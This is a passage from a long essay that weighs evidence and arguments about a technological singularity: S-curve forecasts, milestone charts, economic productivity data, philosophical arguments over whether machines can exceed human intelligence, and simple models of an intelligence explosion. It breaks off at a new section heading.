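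In a longer paper, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis tries to work out how much growth is left. For the sake of argument, he grants Kurzweil a "knee", which he takes to be the moment when a process that still looks exponential starts to have a serious impact on society. The exponential and the S-curve become clearly different, by about 15%, when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling (year 14 in the example above). A process that still looks exponential therefore can't be much past 13%. Modis also thinks that no process can have a serious impact before it reaches about 10%, and he finds knees at 7% to 13% for American oil production, Moore's law and world population. That leaves room for the process to grow by a factor of 7 to 14, which he considers far too little for a singularity.

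The lower limit is the weak part of this argument. Personal computers had already changed office work by the mid-1990s, when a leading processor had a few million transistors. By 2012 it had billions. Chips were therefore having a serious impact at well under 1% of the transistor count they later reached, and Modis's limit would have ruled out most of the growth that followed. He admits that his definition of the knee is subjective.

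Ceilings are also hard to identify in advance. Modis wrote that Internet use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and that outside the US and the European Union it would level off at 33% within ten years. He expected another wave of growth after a lull of about a decade. But Internet use in the US has since passed 90%, and more than two-thirds of the world's population is now online. Growth in the US slowed, as an S-curve implies, but at a much higher level than he expected.

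Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he argues that a new technology takes over when an old one stalls, as happened four times in computing, so the overall trend continues. Modis answers that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which levels off too. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, in three waves.

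Modis is surely right that there is a final ceiling, since nothing physical grows forever. According to Modis, Kurzweil concedes this but thinks growth will reach the ceiling only after the singularity. They therefore disagree about how high the ceiling is, and neither has a good way of measuring it. A huge difference in height makes only a small difference in timing. In the worked example, a ceiling ten times as high would delay the S-curve's midpoint by only 6.6 years. The existence of a ceiling doesn't settle whether exponential growth will end before machines become more intelligent than people.

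### The dispute over the milestone chart

The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had chosen many of the early evolutionary events on his chart arbitrarily. Anyone who can choose which events to count and which to combine can make the gaps between them as long or short as they like.

Kurzweil answered the charge that he chose the events to suit himself by plotting events from 15 supposedly independent lists and showing that these also fall on a straight line. This is a reasonable response, but the data came from Modis, who says that only 12 of the lists were independent. One contributor had given Modis a list without dates, and he filled them in. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. He says that the other 12 lists heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" gave dates for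 the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

Even 15 fully independent lists would share a bias, because everyone who wrote one lives in the present. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, made a related objection to the chart's horizontal axis. Because the axis measures time *before the present*, he argued, the line will always point to a singularity happening about now, whenever someone draws it. (In *The Technium*, Kelly describes a different calculation, in which Kurzweil gets a date of about 2040 from what Kelly calls a very crude comparison of neurons with transistors.)

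Kelly's objection is easiest to see with made-up data. Suppose that people remember one great event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten years ago. Every gap is nine-tenths of the time between the earlier event and the present, and the chart shows a straight line. Someone in the year 1000 whose memory worked the same way would have drawn the same line, with the singularity due at about that time.

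Modis raised this possibility against his own data. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He wrote that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". He later played this down, arguing that people don't forget the most important events, and that his curve depends mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent to have been forgotten.

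That defence has some merit. In Modis's latest list, the last two gaps before the Renaissance are 1,121 and 928 years, while the last two before the present are 46 and 28. Most people's lives changed so little in a typical medieval century that some of this acceleration is probably real, not just an effect of bad memory. But the chart can't show how much of it is real, so it can't support a date for the singularity.

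### The milestones that didn't arrive

Modis has also tried to use the milestones as a test. He assumes that the greatest milestones are equally important and defines importance as the change that a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then

ΔC = I/Δt,

where I is the same for every milestone and Δt is the gap. In the latest version of his list, 103 years separate the Industrial Revolution from modern physics and 28 years separate the Internet from AI. It follows that the Internet brought 3.7 times as much change as the Industrial Revolution. Modis gets this figure from the dates alone, without measuring the effects of either, and many historians would surely dispute it.

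In 2002 Modis fitted two curves to 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. One was an exponential and the other was a bell-shaped curve, which gives the speed of growth along an S-curve. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) compares their forecasts with what happened over the next two decades. On the exponential, new milestones should have arrived in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. On the S-curve, the next two were due in 2033 and 2078. Modis saw nothing in those two decades to compare with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and took this as confirmation that no singularity was approaching. He had reached the same conclusion in an earlier update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, when only three of the exponential's five milestones were due.

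Modis's curve is exponential in the *number of milestones* rather than in years, so the exponential dates bunch together in a way that exponential growth over time never would. Each gap is slightly less than half the one before, so the gaps add up roughly like 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, which never exceeds 12 years. Plotted against calendar time, the curve is a hyperbola. Modis calculated that it would produce a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later.

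This didn't happen, so the extrapolation was wrong if taken literally. But Kurzweil's date is 2045, and Modis himself says the uncertainty in his calculation could easily exceed 20 years. The test is therefore strong evidence against one fitted curve but weaker evidence against Kurzweil.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) revises his earlier count of no milestones in twenty years to one, accepting the emergence of AI in 2023 as comparable to the Internet. AI came ten years earlier than his S-curve forecast and fourteen years later than the first date in the exponential forecast. This is still a poor result for the exponential but no longer a complete success for the S-curve.

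Modis's new list has 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He condensed it from 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked and edited. On the new curve, the next milestone falls at about 2050 and the one after that between 2085 and 2092, with the gaps continuing to lengthen. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) describes the 2050 milestone as the onset of diminishing returns, though he offers the whole method only as a rough guide.

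But Modis's data do not yet show the slowdown. The gaps since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap in the list is longer than the one before it. The forecast gap after AI is 27 to 29 years, about the same as the last one. The first clearly longer gap on his curve would end in about 2085. Another milestone in the early 2030s on the scale of the Internet would be good evidence against him, if people could agree on what qualifies. Modis currently compiles the list and decides whether anything new belongs on it.

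He offers one possible cause for a slowdown. World population growth peaked in the 1990s, some 25 years before the peak of his curve, which is about the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing new ideas. He says this isn't proof. It would also stop mattering if machines started to do much of the inventing.

### Counting inventions and patents

In 2005, the physicist Jonathan Huebner measured innovation more directly. He used a published history of science and technology that listed thousands of innovations, counted how many fell in each period, and divided by the world's population at the time. Innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then declined. He fitted a curve with an upper limit to these data, estimated that technology had already reached 85% of that limit, and expected innovation per person to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by about 2024. By one count, patents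 per thousand technical workers also peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have fallen since.

The most obvious problem with Huebner's measure is that it divides innovations by population. The world's population grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6.5 billion in 2005, so innovations per person could fall by three-quarters while the total number per year still rose. The singularity is a claim about the total. Huebner's ratio is better evidence that each new idea takes more people to produce, which matters a great deal for self-improving machines.

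Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary and that arbitrary measures give meaningless results. The objection is fair, and Myers made the same one about Kurzweil's own chart. Historians need time to recognise which recent inventions were important, so their lists will tend to include too few from the latest decades. They may also count a smartphone as one innovation although it contains thousands. The number of patents depends on patent law, fees and company strategy as well as on how inventive people are.

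One researcher counted milestones and found runaway acceleration, while another counted innovations and found a decline that began in the Victorian era. These results conflict most likely because neither kind of list measures technological progress well.

### Looking for a singularity in the economy

Economic statistics are less open to this sort of selection because government agencies collect them for other purposes. If technology were accelerating in a way that mattered to people, workers would probably produce more and more per hour.

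The economist Robert Gordon has found the opposite. He looks at total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra work and capital don't explain, which economists use as a rough measure of technical progress. In the United States it grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970 but by only 0.6% between 1970 and 1994. It picked up to about 1% during the Internet boom, then fell to 0.4% in the decade to 2014. Gordon thinks growth slowed because electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed nearly every part of life and could do so only once. He sees no sign in the figures that a singularity is approaching.

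Modis reaches a similar conclusion from American GDP. He found that an S-curve fits it better than an exponential does, with a misfit score of 1,112 against 3,250, and he expected growth to slow progressively from 2013. Some of that improvement in fit is automatic, because an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling and so can never fit better.

A post from Econlib (2005) on the economics of Kurzweil's forecasts proposed a benchmark for 2025 of more than five times the 2005 level of output per person. It argued that accelerating growth on that scale would make worries about government debt and the trade deficit trivial. Reaching the benchmark would have taken growth of more than 8% a year for twenty years. American output per person rose by well under half over that period.

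These figures are a particular problem for Kurzweil because, under his law, progress should have been accelerating all along. One defence is that GDP leaves out much of the benefit of new technology. A search engine or an online encyclopedia is free to use, so it adds little to measured output. Another defence is that businesses take decades to reorganise around a new invention. Both points are true to some extent, but they applied to earlier inventions too. GDP never captured the full value of antibiotics or indoor plumbing, so it would have to miss a *growing* share of the benefits to hide an acceleration.

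The most systematic search for a singularity in the economic data is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus. The paper defines the singularity as a point after which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Nordhaus thinks whether this happens depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs. If it can replace them easily, growth speeds up as ever cheaper computing takes over more of the economy, but otherwise the economy remains limited by whatever computers can't supply.

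Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labour with computing. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, describes a typical simulation in which Nordhaus sets it at 1.25. At that value, when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.25% more of it relative to labour. He also assumes that the amount of labour stays constant and that technology makes capital 10% more effective each year. Capital's share of income then slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

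The model implies six things that people should be able to observe as a singularity approaches, and Nordhaus checked each one against economic data:

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found |
| --- | --- |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing down |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising, but would take about a century |
| The prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | Outside computing, they were falling slowly |
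| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was falling slightly |
| Information technology makes up more and more of the capital stock | It did, but would take over a century to dominate |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing down |

Four of the six were moving away from a singularity, and the other two were moving toward one very slowly. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this to mean not before 2100. Nordhaus's 2017 revision, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, keeps the same approach.

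Nordhaus's tests are much better than counting milestones, because he worked out in advance what a singularity should look like and then used data he hadn't chosen for the purpose. They are strong evidence that the American economy was not gradually moving into a singularity in the decades before he wrote, but weaker evidence about the next few decades. The simulation holds the rate of innovation fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that machines will speed up research, and a break of that kind might give little warning in the statistics. His data also end before the boom in large language models. If that boom were leading to an economic singularity of the sort he describes, productivity and wage growth should both start to rise and keep rising. One or two good years would not be enough evidence, since American productivity growth also picked up in the late 1990s and then fell back.

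## Can machines become more intelligent than people?

Growth statistics may show that a singularity hasn't begun, but they can't rule out machines that outthink people. Some skeptics argue on principle that no machine can exceed human intelligence, or that the phrase "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning. If the first claim is true, Good's ultraintelligent machine will never exist, however fast computers improve.

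### The emulation argument

It helps to start with an argument for the other side, because most of these skeptics have to reject some part of it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, sets it out like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
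4. So there will be AI before long, unless something gets in the way.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person. He defines a machine as any system of parts that interact according to laws, as the heart and the kidneys seem to be. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries, and possible obstacles include disasters, loss of interest and deliberate prevention. The claim is modest by the standards of the subject. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

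The first premise is hard to reject without believing that something nonphysical drives behaviour. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for a nonphysical mind that affects neurons in ways no device could copy. Most skeptics therefore dispute the second or third premise.

Chalmers's second argument is that blind variation and selection produced human intelligence, so people who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. But intelligence may have evolved through extraordinary luck. We would still find ourselves on one of the few planets where it happened, so our existence is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to a symposium of 26 articles on the original paper, Chalmers takes this objection seriously enough to rely mainly on the emulation argument.

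Emulation only gets a machine to the human level. As Chalmers admits, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy cleverer. Going further requires another method, such as modifying the copy or improving a machine that learns. A skeptic could accept all four steps and still maintain that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at that limit, given that the human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal. Even at the limit, an emulated engineer running ten times as fast as a person would do a decade's work in a year. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence, but it would probably still put human engineers at a disadvantage when competing for the same job.

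### Consciousness and performance

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block dispute the third premise, arguing that an emulated brain might have no mind. In Searle's best-known example, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

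Whether or not this is right, the example assumes that the answers are good. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence purely by behaviour in his argument. A system that designs better chips than any engineer will transform the chip industry even if it experiences nothing. The reason Searle and Block give for doubting that such a system has a mind is no reason to doubt that someone could build it.

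Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, separates three questions that people tend to treat as one, though their answers can differ: what it takes to simulate the brain's physical activity, to produce awareness, and to explain awareness. Chalmers thinks the right computation would produce both humanlike behaviour and consciousness, but that neither computation nor physics alone can explain consciousness.

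Only the first question bears on whether machines can outperform people. Searle's argument concerns the second, so it isn't relevant here, although it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to live on as a copy in a computer. The arguments of Roger Penrose and of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith remain relevant, because these skeptics deny that a computer could produce all of the behaviour.

### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

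Penrose, the physicist whom Vinge named as an opponent of machine minds, argues from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which derive statements from fixed axioms by mechanical rules. If such a system F is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and can do basic arithmetic, there is a sentence, G(F), that F can't prove. In effect G(F) asserts that F doesn't prove it, so if F is consistent, G(F) is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against machine minds in 1961:

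1. Any computer that does mathematics amounts to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove G(F).
3. A human mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
4. So no computer can do everything a human mathematician can.

The problem is the third step. A mathematician can see that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and there's no reason to think anyone could tell when F is as complicated as a human brain.

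Penrose knows this and words his conclusion more carefully. He claims that mathematicians don't use any procedure they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers accepts this, because it leaves open the possibility that our reasoning is a sound procedure whose soundness we can't check. Penrose replies that we could check it by inspecting the axioms and rules one by one. But a simulated brain wouldn't come as a list of axioms, and any list someone extracted from it might contain rules about as complicated as the brain itself.

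Penrose has a second argument, which Chalmers thinks is much better. Suppose I am F, meaning that F captures every method of proof available to me. My methods are sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true. F′ can't prove that sentence, but I have just derived it using only F and the assumption that I am F. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever F is.

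Chalmers traces the contradiction to another assumption, that I know for certain that my own reasoning is sound. Crediting the idea to discussions with Daryl McCullough, he shows that this assumption causes trouble by itself. Take any reasoner that can do arithmetic and notice its own beliefs, and that is certain of its own consistency. It can construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the reasoner doesn't believe G. It then reasons as follows:

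1. If I believed G, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I don't, because G implies that. So I would be inconsistent.
2. I am consistent, so I don't believe G.
3. Then G is true, and I now believe it.
4. By the first step, I am inconsistent.

Penrose's contradiction doesn't depend on the reasoner being a computer, so it doesn't show that people aren't computers. It may only show that nobody can be certain their own reasoning is sound.

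Penrose (1996) answers that the paradox disappears if the reasoner makes only one kind of claim, that a particular computation never stops. He describes an imaginary non-computational reasoner that gets every such claim right and can trust itself without contradiction. I think he is right that self-trust isn't always paradoxical.

But an advocate of AI can accept that a computer could never be certain of its own soundness. Penrose then has to show that people do have this certainty, and past errors in mathematics are evidence against this. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms of his set theory until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Penrose rightly regards such errors as correctable, but being able to correct mistakes doesn't let people know in advance that none remain.

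He grants that these ways out are "logical possibilities" but calls them implausible. He argues that natural selection wouldn't have given our ancestors an algorithm for advanced mathematics, which they never needed, and more likely favoured a general ability to understand. That's reasonable, but the general ability could itself be computational.

Even if Penrose were right, the second premise of the emulation argument could still be true. He thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can simulate, but these are still physical, so engineers might build a device that uses them. His argument also concerns what mathematicians could prove in principle, with every error corrected. A computer could fall short of that ideal and still prove more theorems in a year than all human mathematicians combined.

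### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards. One of his main charges, which he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, was that researchers commit a "first step fallacy":

1. Success at a limited task is progress towards human-level intelligence only if the same method can go all the way.
2. Nobody has shown that it can.
3. So limited success is no basis for predicting human-level intelligence.

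Someone who climbs a hill, in Dreyfus's comparison, has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on.

Dreyfus also thought the AI of his day was taking the wrong approach. Its programs manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, whereas he thought people cope with the world through bodily skill and a sense of what matters, which nobody can fully write down as rules. According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, a retrospective on his work, he said in 1965 that nothing could be done "directly" towards machines with humanlike intelligence, and advised researchers to aim for a partnership between people and computers.

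Dreyfus was largely right about rules. The field has since moved to networks that learn from examples, and nobody writes down most of what these networks learn. But as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a different kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. He therefore has to reject the second premise only if "emulate" means writing out the mind as rules.

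Some of Dreyfus's narrower claims have held up less well. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was a hostile critic, but robots have since played ping-pong against people.

The fallacy is real, and anyone who extrapolates directly from a good chatbot to a superintelligence commits it. But Dreyfus also said there was no reason to think AI was even possible. The emulation argument is one, and it doesn't rely on any early success in AI. The hill comparison is persuasive partly because we already know that hills don't reach the sky, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the limits of machine learning.

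### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, have written the most ambitious recent case for impossibility. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* went looking for the best technical book against imminent, world-ending AI and settled on theirs. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keep the core argument of the first:

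1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which is a complex dynamic system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets the model run in a computer.
3. So an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence is impossible.

This argument directly attacks Chalmers's second premise. Its own first premise is uncontroversial, but its second is doubtful unless "model" means something very demanding. The weather is a complex system too, and no model can predict the weather in London on a particular afternoon six months from now, yet computers simulate realistic storms every day. Emulating a brain likewise doesn't require predicting what a particular person will do next, since Chalmers asks only for approximately the same patterns of behaviour. The brain may well be harder to simulate than the weather because it keeps rewiring itself as it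 learns, but that doesn't make emulation impossible.

Chalmers gave a similar answer to a commentator who thought the brain too complex to emulate. He allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates "are not science".

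A bigger problem is that Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows from the two premises only if a machine must run a model of the brain to match human intelligence. Engineers built aircraft without modelling a bird's nervous system, and chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating a human brain. General intelligence may be different, but that needs a separate argument.

Smith has also put the claim less absolutely. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe did not expect one soon. If such a revolution could overcome the barriers, the argument shows at most that today's mathematics isn't enough.

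### Is there a ladder to climb?

Other skeptics think that the question itself is confused. The fullest version comes from Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*:

1. Intelligence consists of many different abilities, with no single scale that combines them.
2. "Smarter than humans" would make sense only on a single scale.
3. So the phrase is meaningless.

To support the first premise, Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody knows how. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which placed fish below reptiles and reptiles below people. Biologists now draw a branching tree in which every living species has been evolving for the same length of time.

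The most recent version of the argument is a reply to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) answer that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, and that a language model has no body and no stake in anything. They accept that such a model will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code, but say it is hopeless at some things any child can do.

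The first premise is probably true, but the second is false. The best reply is Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post that answers Kelly directly. Its example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several distinct skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is still better at it than the post's author, because they beat him at all of them.

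Whether a machine is better than a person overall can depend on how much each ability counts. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of three abilities. A machine that scores 6, 7 and 6 is better however the abilities are weighted. A machine that scores 9, 9 and 2 is better if the three count equally, averaging 6.7 to the person's 5. But if the third ability counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, the person is better, by 5 to 3.4. Riemer and Peter describe today's AI as uneven in this way. They are right that there's no overall answer for such a machine, but there could be one for a future machine that scores higher than people on every ability.

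A commenter on the Princeton post objected that we know which skills make up centre field but not which make up intelligence. This is a good objection to listing the components of the mind, but we can avoid it by listing tasks instead, such as proving theorems, designing chips or running a company. Surveys of AI researchers already take this approach, with questions about machines that perform every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That definition requires no theory of intelligence and no common scale. Chalmers does the same when he restates his argument in terms of a specific ability such as programming.

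A machine also doesn't have to be better than people at everything to matter. People decide what happens to the forest even though squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are buried. A machine that surpassed every scientist at research would have enormous effects even if it couldn't fold laundry.

Kelly accepts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions. His stronger argument is that no single AI will do everything better, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, none of them very well. He adds that, two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

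But a trade-off only limits what engineers can achieve with a given set of resources. A modern car is faster, safer and more economical than one from 1920, although its designers had to trade these qualities off against one another. Kelly's principle implies that a specialised AI will usually beat a general one of the same size, but not that a person will beat the general one. A company could also combine many specialised systems, and it would matter little to customers whether the result counted as one entity.

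Kelly also argues that only brainlike tissue will produce very humanlike thought at a useful speed, and that making such tissue would cost more than having a baby. He may be right, but this is an objection only to humanlike machines, and he himself says that AI's chief asset will be thinking differently from people.

The same distinction answers much of what Riemer and Peter say about bodies and needs. A system can draft a contract well without having a stake in it. If some tasks do turn out to require a body, Chalmers's reply is to give the AI one, and he says the same about culture. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object that comparing AI with an individual's intelligence leaves out something essential about human intelligence. That raises the standard, since a machine would have to compete with people who work together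 and share what they know, but machines can work together too.

The lack of a single scale of intelligence undermines the idea of a single moment when machines overtake us. Princeton CITP expects them to pass us gradually, in one ability after another, and thinks this has been happening for years. The lack of a scale also makes isolated results harder to interpret. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a single scale as firmly as Kelly does, and expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with subhuman ones. They conclude that a silly mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a brilliant IQ test score doesn't show that it has broad abilities. Riemer and Peter's examples of childish failures and the high test scores that believers quote are therefore both weak evidence about what AI can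 do on other tasks.

Kelly's last objection would apply even to a machine that beat us at every kind of thinking. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and experiments on living cells can't go faster than the cells themselves. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. Kelly agrees that such machines could speed up science, but his objection is a good reason to doubt that they could do so overnight. It doesn't show that the machines are impossible.

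## Would a self-improving machine set off an intelligence explosion?

A skeptic can accept that machines will surpass people and still expect no singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but added that people might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". He rejected only Good's claim that a machine able to design a better machine would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

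### From AI to AI++

Chalmers breaks that step into smaller ones. Philosophical Disquisitions' *the singularity overview and framework* (2012) sets out his shorthand, in which AI+ is any AI more intelligent than people and AI++ is the vastly more intelligent kind that an explosion would produce. Chalmers sets a high bar for AI++, which has to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline, the argument is:

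1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. People will soon improve the method that produced it, so there will be AI+.
3. An AI+ is better than people at designing AI, so it will design a system more intelligent than itself, which will do the same in turn.
4. After enough generations there will be AI++.

The fourth step requires a stronger assumption than the third. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then after 73 generations the latest system is a thousand times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the systems keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

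To rule this out, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His one example in its defense is Alan Turing. He says Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important.

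Thorstad makes two good objections to this. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Second, intelligence is not the same as design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers himself thought denying the proportionality thesis was the most promising way to resist his argument, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator in the symposium on his paper concentrated on it.

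### A model of the feedback loop

A simple equation shows how much depends on this premise:

dI/dt = cI^k.

Here I is the intelligence of the best machine, c is the speed of progress at the start, and k measures how strongly extra intelligence speeds up further progress. Doubling I multiplies the speed of progress by 2^k. Setting I = 1 at the start, the solution is

I(t) = (1 + (1 − k)ct)^(1/(1 − k)),

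except when k = 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth, e^(ct). With c = 0.1 a year, intelligence grows like this:

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

All three machines start improving themselves at the same speed. At k = 0.5, each doubling of intelligence takes longer than the one before (8.3 years, then 11.7). At k = 1, which corresponds to Chalmers's thesis if every generation takes the same time, each doubling takes 6.9 years. At k = 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the one before (5.9 years, then 4.1, then 2.9), and infinitely many fit into 20 years.

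Skeptics of the explosion are in effect arguing that k is below 1, or soon will be. But a low k doesn't guarantee slow progress, because c matters too. At k = 0.5, the machine in the table would take about 612 years to become a thousand times as intelligent, but only about six if progress started a hundred times as fast.

Thorstad's first reason for skepticism is that runaway growth has a low prior probability and so needs extraordinary evidence. His example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the idea. In the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The objection is strong against a claim like that but weaker against more modest ones. A machine ten times as good as any human researcher would still change the world, even though it would fall well short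 of the growth Thorstad is attacking.

### Is there a natural scale for k?

Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. The same machine would have k = 1 on the original scale and k = 0 on the logarithmic one, so the value of k depends on how we measure I.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

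The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains that the usual rating for both games, the Elo score, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If one player is ten times as strong as another on the basic measure, the odds of the stronger player winning are ten to one. A program whose Elo score rises linearly is therefore getting exponentially stronger on the basic measure. Both descriptions are correct, but neither scale measures how good a system is at designing its successor, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

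Thorstad and Pinker are right that faster hardware doesn't by itself make a machine more intelligent. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. But a machine that can already do AI research would get more of it done if it worked faster.

### Can a machine improve its own way of learning?

Walsh thinks one of his strongest arguments is that being good at a task differs from being able to *get better* at it. By 2016 neural networks had made dramatic progress in recognising speech and images, but this had not improved the learning algorithms themselves, which people had slowly refined. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to learn how to learn, and average IQ has risen only slowly over a century.

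This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but whether it still holds depends on which tasks machines are good at, and AI research is a task they could be good at. Ord lists several ways AI has since helped with that research, including finding better ways to train neural networks, designing a faster method of multiplying matrices, and writing code for new AI systems. These are small steps, and they don't show how much faster AI research has become, but Walsh can no longer say that AI contributes nothing to its own methods.

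He also objects that believers have no good reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin, he argues, taught us that we aren't special, and an AI slightly smarter than people may be far below the level at which a runaway begins. He is right that nothing special happens at an IQ of 100 or any other human score. But human researchers currently do most of the work of improving AI, so the point at which machines can replace them does matter, though reaching it may not start a runaway.

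Many of these doubts are compatible with believing in the singularity. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) matches all six of Walsh's arguments with arguments from his own earlier paper, published a year before Walsh's. He also considers the evidence on the other side and leans towards thinking that a singularity will happen.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

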